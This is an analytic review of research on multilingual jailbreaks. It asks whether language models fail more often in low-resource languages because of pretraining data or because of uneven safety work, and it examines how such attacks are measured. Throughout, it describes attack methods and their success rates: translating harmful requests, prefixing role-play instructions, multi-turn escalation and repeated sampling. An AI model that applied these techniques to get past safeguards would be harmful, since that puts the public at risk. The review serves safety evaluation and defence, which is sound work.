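# Why language models are jailbroken more easily in some languages: pretraining data or developers' safety work

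## The two explanations and what each predicts

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Sometimes translating the request is enough, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Zulu or Bengali. The easiest language to jailbreak a model in varies by model, and for some models it is English.

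Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus that holds far more of some languages than of others. The other is the safety pipeline, meaning everything a developer does for safety after pretraining. To make a model harder to jailbreak in Zulu, for example, the developer needs more Zulu text of every kind if the cause is pretraining, but needs examples of refusals in Zulu, testers who speak Zulu and filters that work in Zulu if the cause is the safety pipeline.

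### From pretraining to a finished chatbot

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to better predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model gets most of its command of a language from this stage, along with most of its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Languages with little text online make up little of the training data, and models are much less skilled in them as a result. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of the web.

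A pretrained model can only continue text. Instruction tuning makes it an assistant: the developer trains it further on requests paired with good answers. If nearly all the pairs are in English, the model may handle requests in other languages clumsily. When Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, sent requests in Guarani and Hmong to GPT-4, it often just named the language or translated the request into English. (Thin pretraining could produce the same symptom, which is the whole difficulty in miniature.)

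Safety training comes next or happens at the same time. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first uses those judgements to train a separate "reward model" that scores answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Most safety training data is in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives practical reasons why that is slow to change. Native speakers willing to do such sensitive work are expensive and take time to recruit, and machine translation does not supply local references. Developers could ask another language model to write or translate the harmful examples, but that model often refuses because of its own safety training.

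Next comes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer patches what they find with more training or with filters on requests and answers. A red team that works in English will mostly find faults that appear in English, and a filter built on English examples may miss the same content in Javanese.

### Resource level

Researchers usually call the amount of text that exists in a language its resource level. They mostly estimate it from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A language with more than 1% of the pages is high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT across 34 languages, used these thresholds and added an "extremely low" class below 0.01%.

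Burkert and colleagues report that English has 41.06% of pages, German 5.98%, Korean 0.84%, Arabic 0.65%, Thai 0.37% and Nepali 0.053%. Yoruba had 0.0009% in the early-2025 crawl that *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) used, or roughly one page for every 48,000 in English.

The classes are approximate. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted 30 languages this way and classed Indonesian as medium-resource, but its share of the web is now 1.10%, which would make it high-resource. Yong and colleagues used a taxonomy that also counts labelled data, so they classed Arabic and Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as medium-resource, each one class higher than in Deng and colleagues' paper. A language's share of the web is also only a proxy for its share of a particular developer's corpus, which is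 usually secret.

### How the problem came to light

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators marked each answer as harmful help, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful help for 0.96% of the instructions in English. The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages is 79%.

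The 79% figure counts an instruction as a success if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. This is a reasonable measure of the threat, because an attacker with a translation tool can try all four. But it overstates how weak GPT-4 was in a given language, because it allows four attempts per instruction, compared with one in English. The individual rates were 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani, an average of about 35%. Counted the same way as the 79%, the rate was 21.92% for the medium-resource group (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew) and 10.96% for the high-resource group (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi). The gap is real on either count, but the low-resource rate in a like-for-like comparison with English is 53% at most.

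Deng and colleagues built a more careful test, MultiJail, which researchers still use. It starts with 315 harmful English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic red-teaming collection. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, three from each resource class, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. Including the English originals, MultiJail has 3,150 prompts.

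The team tested the translated prompts on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two settings. In the "unintentional" setting, the model gets only the translated prompt, as it might from an ordinary user. In the "intentional" setting, the prompt follows an English role-play instruction that was popular at the time on a site for sharing jailbreaks. The figures below show the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, averaged across the three languages in each resource class.

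| | ChatGPT, prompt alone | GPT-4, prompt alone | ChatGPT, with added instruction | GPT-4, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.95 | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| High-resource | 4.34 | 3.60 | 81.90 | 40.21 |
| Medium-resource | 11.32 | 4.13 | 81.48 | 37.14 |
| Low-resource | 14.92 | 10.16 | 79.37 | 44.76 |

With the prompt alone, the rate of unsafe answers rises as a language's resource level falls. Adding the malicious instruction nearly eliminates this trend, perhaps because, as Deng and colleagues suggest, the instruction has a much larger effect than the language does. A ranking of languages therefore means little without the test conditions that produced it.

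The class averages also hide large differences between languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts but only 7.94% of the Swahili ones, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Even in the data that made the resource gradient famous, a language's share of web text only loosely predicted its rate of unsafe answers.

### What the pretraining explanation predicts

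In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated one set of safety examples into several languages and trained Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, on a mixture with an equal share of each language. Harmful answers fell much less in the low-resource languages. Because the safety data was balanced, they argued that the difference probably came from pretraining.

According to the pretraining explanation, safety training can cover only a small sample of harmful requests, so developers rely on the model to generalize and refuse similar ones. For refusal to generalize to Hausa, the model has to process a Hausa request much as it processes the English equivalent, which it does less well if its pretraining data contained little Hausa. Adding refusals written in Hausa to the safety training may not help much either, because the model can learn little from examples in a language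 it barely handles.

If this is right, four things should follow:

- Models pretrained on similar web text should be weak in the same languages, whoever built them.
- Attack success rates should rise as resource level falls. (When Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, looked for this in five developers' models, they found it in two.)
- The gap should survive safety training that gives every language the same amount of data.
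- More pretraining text in a language, with everything else unchanged, should shrink that language's gap.

The second prediction has a limit, because a model must know a language fairly well to give harmful help in it. About two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, which is much of the reason those languages scored below Zulu. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues translated the malicious instruction as well as the prompt, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the biggest drop in low-resource languages. So the pretraining explanation implies that the danger should peak in languages where the model can write a usable answer but refusal has not carried over. A low rate in the smallest languages would not be evidence against this explanation.

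### What the pipeline explanation predicts

Both 2023 teams leaned towards developers' safety work as the explanation. Deng and colleagues wrote that models learn their other languages in pretraining, and that later safety tuning, mostly in English, doesn't regulate those abilities. Yong and colleagues blamed the uneven amount of safety data across languages, but conceded that their experiment showed how the attack works and not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4.

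On this view a language is weak because a particular developer neglected it, and the predictions change accordingly:

- The ranking of languages should differ from one developer to another.
- Two models with the same pretraining and different later training should have different rankings.
- Safety data in a language should close that language's gap.

The pipeline explanation is also compatible with English reversal, in which a model is more easily jailbroken in English than in other languages. If web share alone determined safety, English would be the safest language for every model. But pretraining gives a model the ability to provide harmful help as well as to recognise a harmful request, and the ability to provide that help is greatest in English, so a model without safety training may be least safe in English. Vicuna, an open chatbot without specific safety tuning, gave unsafe answers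 to 57.14% of the English MultiJail prompts and to an average of 28.78% in the three low-resource languages, where most of its output was unusable. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later reported reversal in models that did have safety training. It found that 22 of 61 model configurations were weakest in English, and that these were clustered by developer.

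### Why comparing developers cannot settle it

Rankings that differ by developer support the pipeline explanation less than they seem to, because developers also differ in their pretraining. For example, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, think the corpus for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, probably has a larger share of Chinese than Common Crawl does. If Qwen were unusually safe in Chinese, the extra text and Alibaba's safety work in its home language would explain it equally well. Yoo and colleagues found differences between languages inside a Qwen model, but say they cannot test either possible source of those differences without access to the pretraining and later training data. Even Meta, which published Llama 2's weights, did not reveal which languages its safety data covered.

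Comparing languages within one model has the same problem, because the languages with the most web text also tend to get the most attention from developers later. Burkert and colleagues put ten languages in a top tier partly because every major laboratory gives them dedicated later training and evaluation, and eight of the ten are above the 1% line. Both explanations therefore predict a safety gap that follows resource level. The two exceptions, Korean and Arabic, are more useful for separating the explanations because they get that investment despite having less web text than Czech or Indonesian. If developers' safety work matters most, Korean and Arabic should be safer than Czech and Indonesian.

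The two causes are hard to separate in an early success, SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages. On MultiJail, it had lower unsafe rates than both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Thai (4.44%), Vietnamese (2.86%) and Javanese (6.03%), while its rates were 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili. Deng and colleagues credited language-specific safety tuning, but SeaLLM's developers had also added pretraining in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, so the result fits either explanation.

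What can separate the causes is an experiment that holds one fixed and varies the other:

- *Same pretrained model, different safety data.* *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Llama models whose refusals have been stripped out and retrains them on one of four mixtures: all twelve languages equally, six high-resource languages, English alone, or everything except English. Any difference between the results must come from the later training. The mixtures differ in size too, however, from 2,889 examples for English alone to 34,668 for all twelve languages, so quantity needs watching as well as language.
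- *Same safety data, different pretraining.* Shen and colleagues gave identical safety training to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. A smaller gap in ALMA would count for the pretraining explanation.
- *Both varied in a grid.* Take a base model with little Swahili and one with a lot, and train each with and without Swahili refusals. This needs four models, but it alone can detect an interaction, such as safety data that works only once the model knows enough Swahili to learn from it.

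An easier test is to compare the same model before and after safety training, but this gives limited evidence about which explanation is right. Before safety training, a model answers harmful requests in every language, so a gap between languages can hardly appear until the model learns to refuse. A gap that appears during safety training could therefore still come from the pretraining data.

Deng and colleagues ran a small experiment of the first kind in 2023. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 request-and-answer pairs in ten languages, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. English had started at 0.63%, so the gap shrank by more than half with no new pretraining. This supports the explanation based on developers' safety work. However, in runs with larger shares of safety data, the model's accuracy on two tests of ordinary language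 understanding dropped, from 46.67% with no safety data to 35.28% with only safety data. Part of such a gain in safety may therefore come from the model becoming less useful in general.

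## Measuring vulnerability in each language fairly

Researchers need to confirm that a model is most vulnerable to jailbreaks in Swahili before they try to explain why. To measure an attack success rate, they translate the prompts, the model reads and answers them, and a person or a judge model (a language model that labels answers as safe or harmful) classifies the answers. If any of these steps goes wrong more often in one language than in another, it can create a false gap in the measured rates or hide a real one.

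### Counting useless answers

Models often give useless answers in languages they barely know, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Shen and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same harmful prompts in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, machine-translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 sort them into three kinds. A harmful answer engages with the request and contains harmful content. A harmless one recognises the malicious intent and refuses. An irrelevant one is nonsense or misses the instruction. They then calculated two rates:

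- harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)
- following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all answers)

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, so it measures how often the model helped when it understood the request. Multiplying the two rates gives harmful answers as a share of all answers, which is the figure Deng and colleagues report. The first two columns below are Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-4, and the third is the product of those two.

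| Language | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Harmful, as % of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38 | 72 | 27 |
| Javanese | 34 | 79 | 27 |
| Hausa | 32 | 76 | 24 |
| Maori | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Luo | 28 | 75 | 21 |
| Kamba | 28 | 65 | 18 |
| Urdu | 27 | 72 | 19 |
| Armenian | 26 | 82 | 21 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25 | 72 | 18 |
| Nine high-resource languages | 0–2 | 98–100 | 0–2 |

The gap between the low-resource and high-resource languages is large by either metric, but the order within the low-resource group depends on which one is used. Kamba and Luo tie on harmful rate, but GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 21% of the Luo prompts and 18% of the Kamba ones, because it understood fewer prompts in Kamba. Armenian has a lower harmful rate than Kamba but a higher share of harmful answers overall.

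For a weaker model, the choice of whether to count unusable answers can reverse the result. Deng and colleagues measured unsafe answers as a share of all answers. By that measure, Vicuna, the chatbot without specific safety tuning, did worse in English (57.14%) than in Swahili (40.95%). But 53.33% of its Swahili answers were unusable and only 5.71% were safe. Leaving out the unusable answers raises the unsafe share to 88% in Swahili, compared with 60% in English.

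The harmful share of all answers better measures how much harmful help people can get from the model. Having the two rates separately helps in finding the cause of a gap, since one concerns refusal and the other basic competence. Even the harmful rate is not a perfectly fair comparison, because it covers different prompts in each language. The prompts a model understands in Kamba, for example, may be the shorter and plainer ones.

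### Bad translations and misunderstood prompts

An irrelevant answer may mean that the translator garbled the prompt or that the model could not understand a good translation. Deng and colleagues separated these causes by testing ChatGPT twice, once with native speakers' translations and once with Google Translate's. The average unsafe rate across nine languages was 10.19% with the human translations and 11.15% with the machine ones. Machine translation made little difference in this test, though this may not hold for languages that Google Translate handles badly.

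Researchers can also have people check the prompts. For 11 of their dataset's languages, Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who speak the language to rate the prompts, which language models had generated and translated. The experts rated the prompts' naturalness 4.43 out of 5 on average and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but each language had only one or two raters.

Researchers can also test the model's understanding directly. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took harmful English requests and translated only the instruction ("write a script") or only the harmful content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated, in both Spanish and Chinese. In a separate run, the team asked Gemini to state the request in each prompt, and it identified both parts for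 70.4% of the prompts. Among these prompts, the difference in refusal rates was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, so misunderstanding probably did not cause it. Zhou and colleagues treat this only as a check, because translation itself affects which prompts the model understands.

A model can also seem safer in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests often framed as long role-play. Harmfulness scores were lower in every other language than in English. Refusals rose in several languages, but they only partly explain the difference, because answers that did not refuse also scored lower outside English (for Llama 3.1 8B, 51 out of 100, against 73 in English). This is probably because the models follow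 long role-play instructions less competently in other languages.

Part of that drop may come from the test's limit on answer length. The test stopped each answer at 768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and non-English scripts need more tokens for the same content. The limit therefore cut off more of the non-English answers, and a truncated answer looks less specific and less harmful. A higher limit reduces this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that 10.0% of answers were cut short with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and that the figure for Gemini was 0.8% with a limit of 4,096.

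### Judges that err differently by language

The choice of judge can change a result completely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated Yong and colleagues' attack with the same four low-resource languages on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They too counted a request as a success if it worked in any of the four, and they scored the answers in three ways:

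- Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 96.0%.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%.
- A Qwen3 model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%.

This attack was the most effective of the eight in the study by the first two measures and the least effective by the third. The team read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

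Some studies count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful jailbreak. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, counts a jailbreak as successful whenever its judge model does not label the answer a refusal. It translates answers into English before judging them, because the judge is less reliable in other languages, but a garbled answer can still count as a success.

Judges that look for actual harm make mistakes too, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out what those mistakes do to a comparison. If α is the true attack success rate, the judge will on average report

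measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of other answers it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its errors lean towards misses on the first and false alarms on the second.

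A judge's false alarms distort the measured rate most when the model rarely helps with harmful requests, as is usually the case with plain translated prompts. Suppose a model helps with 5% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in English and 10% in Swahili, the measured rates will be 6.4% for English and 14.0% for Swahili, a gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

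Differences of this size do occur. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) judged the answers of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, with a guard model, a classifier built to filter harmful content. The guard flagged 1.6% of the answers to harmless English prompts and 10.4% of those to harmless Swahili prompts. It flagged only 6.2% of the answers to Swahili attack prompts, a smaller share than for the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were designed to look dangerous and nobody checked their machine translations, so some of those flags may be correct. Still, a 6.2% attack success rate measured with this guard is very weak evidence about Tiny Aya's safety in Swahili.

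Other guards err in the opposite direction. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. If a model gave harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both languages, the guard would flag 15.6% of answers in Hindi and 19.1% in English, not counting false alarms, so Hindi would look safer than it is.

Whether a guard over-flags a language or misses harm in it depends partly on the guard's training data. An earlier version, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), was at first trained on data in which only the harmful half of the examples had been translated. It learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The cut-off score also matters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested guards that flag any request they rate at least 50% likely to be harmful. With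 the same cut-off for every language, a guard over-flags languages where its scores tend to be high and misses harm where they tend to be low.

A judge can be less accurate in English than in another language. Nikkumbh and colleagues labelled 120 answers by hand and compared several judges' verdicts with their labels. PolyGuard-Ministral, another guard model, matched the labels on 18 of 30 Korean answers and 11 of 30 English ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of more general work on judging answer quality, describes low agreement between model judges and people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia.

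The most direct check is to have native speakers read a sample of answers. After Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmless instructions, the guard flagged 17.9% of its answers to Korean attack prompts, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean readers from outside the team, who did not know which version of the model had written each answer, also found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large. Readers also disagreed with each other, as one of the authors had read smaller samples and detected no rise.

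Changing the judge affects the measured rates of unsafe answers more than the comparisons between languages. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, replacing one judge with another raised the share of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same Gemini answers, but the effect of translating the harmful content only changed from 11.5 points to 9.9. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar result from telling models to reply either in English or in the language of a web page. Both judges found more harm in replies in the page's language for Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and less for Swahili. A ranking of languages within one study is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of percentages between studies, though it could still be wrong if both judges have the same weakness in the same language.

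Judges also recognise refusals more accurately than harm. Zhou and colleagues checked their two judges against 185 answers labelled by two people. The judges agreed with the human labels on refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on harmful help in 178 and 177.

### How many attempts and how many prompts

A model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the chance of a harmful answer is p on each attempt, the chance of at least one in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain English requests to Llama 2, and their strictest judge found no harmful answers when each request was sent once. With 100 attempts per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

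A fair comparison therefore gives each language the same number of attempts. Variations in wording count as extra attempts, as the four languages did in Yong and colleagues' 79% figure. Neuwinger and colleagues built prompts from templates with slots for harmful terms. They found that testing only one filled-in version of each template missed roughly half of the templates that could get a harmful answer.

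The number of prompts limits how small a gap between languages a test can detect. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n prompts. A measured rate of 10% has a margin of about 3.3 points with MultiJail's 315 prompts and 8.6 points with 47 prompts. A researcher needs about 430 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate, if each language's prompts are treated as a separate sample.

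Using the same prompts in every language helps because researchers can then look only at those where the outcome differs. Zhou and colleagues' 5.3-point difference in Spanish comes from 14 of the 188 prompts. Gemini refused 12 of them only when the instruction was in Spanish, and the other 2 only when the harmful content was in Spanish. In a single test, a split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). But the team had planned six such tests, which made a false positive more likely, and the result was no longer significant after correcting for this (p = 0.065).

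Searching for a model's weakest language makes this problem worse because it favors languages whose measured rates came out too high by chance. Suppose ten languages all have a true rate of 10%, and a researcher tests 50 prompts in each. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 13 points on average. With 315 prompts in each, they will still differ by about 5.

### A study of four African languages

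Most of these problems come up in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026). Marx and Dunaiski tested Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiZulu and isiXhosa, with English for comparison, on seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2 Flash. All four African languages are low-resource. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%.

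Marx and Dunaiski took single English requests from MultiJail. For multi-turn attacks, in which the user works towards the harmful request over several messages, they used 537 English conversations that had already succeeded as jailbreaks. They translated everything with Google Translate, translated it back into English and measured how closely the result matched the original. To keep only good translations, they required scores at least one standard deviation above the language's average on three separate measures, which left 47 single prompts and 55 conversations.

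In the single-turn test, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4%, or about eight prompts, in isiZulu and 13.0%, or about six, in Kiswahili). Language clearly affected whether answers were harmful, harmless or unrelated, but its effect was not statistically significant when Marx and Dunaiski compared harmful answers with all others (p = 0.089).

The study concludes that language does not determine whether an answer is harmful, but its test cannot establish this. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for all seven models, and testing each model separately is a poor way to detect such a consistent pattern. With 47 prompts per language, even a true difference between rates of 5% and 15% would usually not be statistically significant for a single model. The results suggest that any effect of plain translation on these models was small,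 but the study could not measure it precisely.

Marx and Dunaiski also argue that developers have made translation attacks much less effective since 2023, when Deng and colleagues reported a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili. But that figure is for prompts with an added malicious instruction. With the translated prompt alone, ChatGPT's rate was 7.94%. Marx and Dunaiski also sent the translated prompt alone, so 7.94% is the right comparison. DeepSeek's rate in their study was higher, at 13.0%, so this comparison shows no dramatic improvement in Swahili.

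The multi-turn attacks worked far better, and their success differed significantly by language (p < 0.001). Success rates in English ranged from 52.7% of conversations for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. The English rates may be high partly because the conversations had all been chosen for having worked in English.

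Marx and Dunaiski then had native speakers correct the translated opening message and carry on the conversation themselves for up to ten messages. Three people tested each language except Kiswahili, which had one tester. The table shows the share of conversations that produced harmful answers.

| Language | Automated (%) | Human testers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73 | 88.05 | +15.32 |
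| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 | +20.04 |
| Kiswahili | 62.34 | 63.33 | +0.99 |
| isiZulu | 49.09 | 61.74 | +12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 | +12.31 |

They took the gains in isiZulu and isiXhosa to confirm that bad translation had held the automated attacks back, and called translation quality the critical factor in success. However, the success rate also rose in English, by 15.32 points, where no translation was involved. If bad translation had been the main obstacle, isiZulu and isiXhosa should have gained more than English, but they gained less.

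Using human testers also changed several other things. The automated test sent a fixed series of messages whatever the model replied, while people could adapt to each reply. The testers also decided for themselves whether a conversation had turned harmful. The two columns cover different models, too. People tested only GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, while the automated percentages match whole numbers out of 385, or 55 conversations on each of the seven models. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, would raise the average even if the human testers were no better at jailbreaking than the script.

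The other evidence for the claim is a correlation of 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success. The paper does not give the number of data points, but it almost certainly compares averages for four or five languages, because a quality score could hardly correlate that highly with the yes-or-no outcomes of individual conversations. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The models' own command of each language would also explain the pattern at least as well as the quality of Google's translations does, since the automated success rate across the four African languages has a correlation of 0.96 with share of Common Crawl.

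Bad translation could still partly explain the results, since isiZulu and isiXhosa also produced more unrelated and garbled answers. A better test would keep the conversation fixed and change only the translation, as Deng and colleagues did with single prompts.

Differences between the testers were larger than most differences between the languages. Success rates ranged from 29.17% to 78.79% among the three isiZulu testers and from 36.67% to 74.07% among the three isiXhosa testers. In the paper's breakdown by model, the isiZulu and isiXhosa averages across models equal the rates of the most successful tester in each language, while the English average equals the rate of the least successful one. The breakdown therefore makes the two African languages look closer to English than they were.

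That breakdown also rests on very small samples. In isiZulu, the success rate was 90.9% on GPT-4o (10 of 11 conversations) and 72.7% on Grok (8 of 11). If the two developers' models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time (p ≈ 0.59 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if Grok had given harmful answers in 4 or fewer of its 11 conversations.

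## Comparing the weakest languages across models

Researchers who put the same prompts to several models have found some support for both explanations. Small open models tend to be weak in the same languages, nearly all of them low-resource, as the pretraining explanation predicts. Commercial models differ more from one another, as the safety-work explanation predicts, and some are weakest in English.

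### Open models before and after translation

Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English test set, and on translations of those requests into 59 other languages. They repeated the test in 43 other languages with 500 requests from WildGuardMix, many of which present the harmful part as role-play or fiction. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer, averaged over languages in the "translated" columns.

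| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

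Translating the requests made Olmo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and the two Apertus models (from a Swiss research initiative) easier to jailbreak in nearly every language. Meta's Llama was most vulnerable in English on both sets of requests. Of these seven models, Olmo tied for the safest on the English HarmBench requests but was the least safe on the translated ones, while Llama went from the least safe to the middle.

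The team filled its translated templates with new harmful terms, so the translated prompts are not exact translations and may be easier or harder to refuse than the originals. But every model received the same prompts, so this does not easily explain why the rate rose for Olmo and fell for Llama.

The results also depend on the prompt set. Translation lowered the rate for Google's Gemma on HarmBench but raised it on WildGuardMix. Localised prompts, which replace a generic term with a local group, event or institution, had lower rates than translated prompts for most models, but a higher rate for Apertus 8B on HarmBench (12.2%, against 10.1%).

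Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS both show almost no gap, but for different reasons. GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built from the same HarmBench templates, while Qwen3.5 refused 3.5%. A model that refuses as readily as GPT-OSS will look equally safe in every language, though some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

### Weakest languages in six models

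*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on the same 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages. The table shows unsafe answers as a percentage of all prompts, for English and four of the other languages.

| Model | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
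| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

All four open models (Qwen and Llama) were weakest in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, the three low-resource languages in the study. The weakest language varied between models, even those from the same developer. Qwen2.5 14B was weakest in Swahili and the 7B version in Telugu, and both results held on a second set of 520 AdvBench requests.

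Claude Sonnet 4 was least safe in English and Swahili, giving unsafe answers to 6.0% of prompts in each, compared with 1.5% in Bengali. This is weak evidence that English is less safe than Bengali, because the difference is between 12 prompts and 3. The pattern disappeared on AdvBench, where Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 2 of the 520 requests in English, 4 in Bengali and 8 in Swahili.

The Llama results are hard to reconcile with Neuwinger and colleagues'. The two teams measured nearly the same rate of unsafe answers in English for the 70B models, 13.5% for Llama 3.1 and 13.0% for Llama 3.3. In Bengali, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 38.0% of prompts, while Llama 3.3's rate must have been below 13.0%, because English was its weakest language. Meta may have made the later version much safer outside English, but the studies also used different judges and translated prompts, and either difference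 could explain part of the gap.

A clearer disagreement between models appears when the prompts include an attack. Atil and colleagues added a fixed set of instructions that other researchers had optimised against GPT-4o, and translated the whole prompt:

| | Turkish (%) | Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 5.0 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HarmBench | 44.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 2.9 | 92.5 |
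| Claude Sonnet 4, AdvBench | 50.6 | 12.3 |

Both models received the same text in the same two languages, but the language in which the attack worked better was different for each model, on both sets of requests. A flaw in the Bengali translation could make the attack stronger or weaker for every model, but it could hardly strengthen the attack against one and weaken it against the other.

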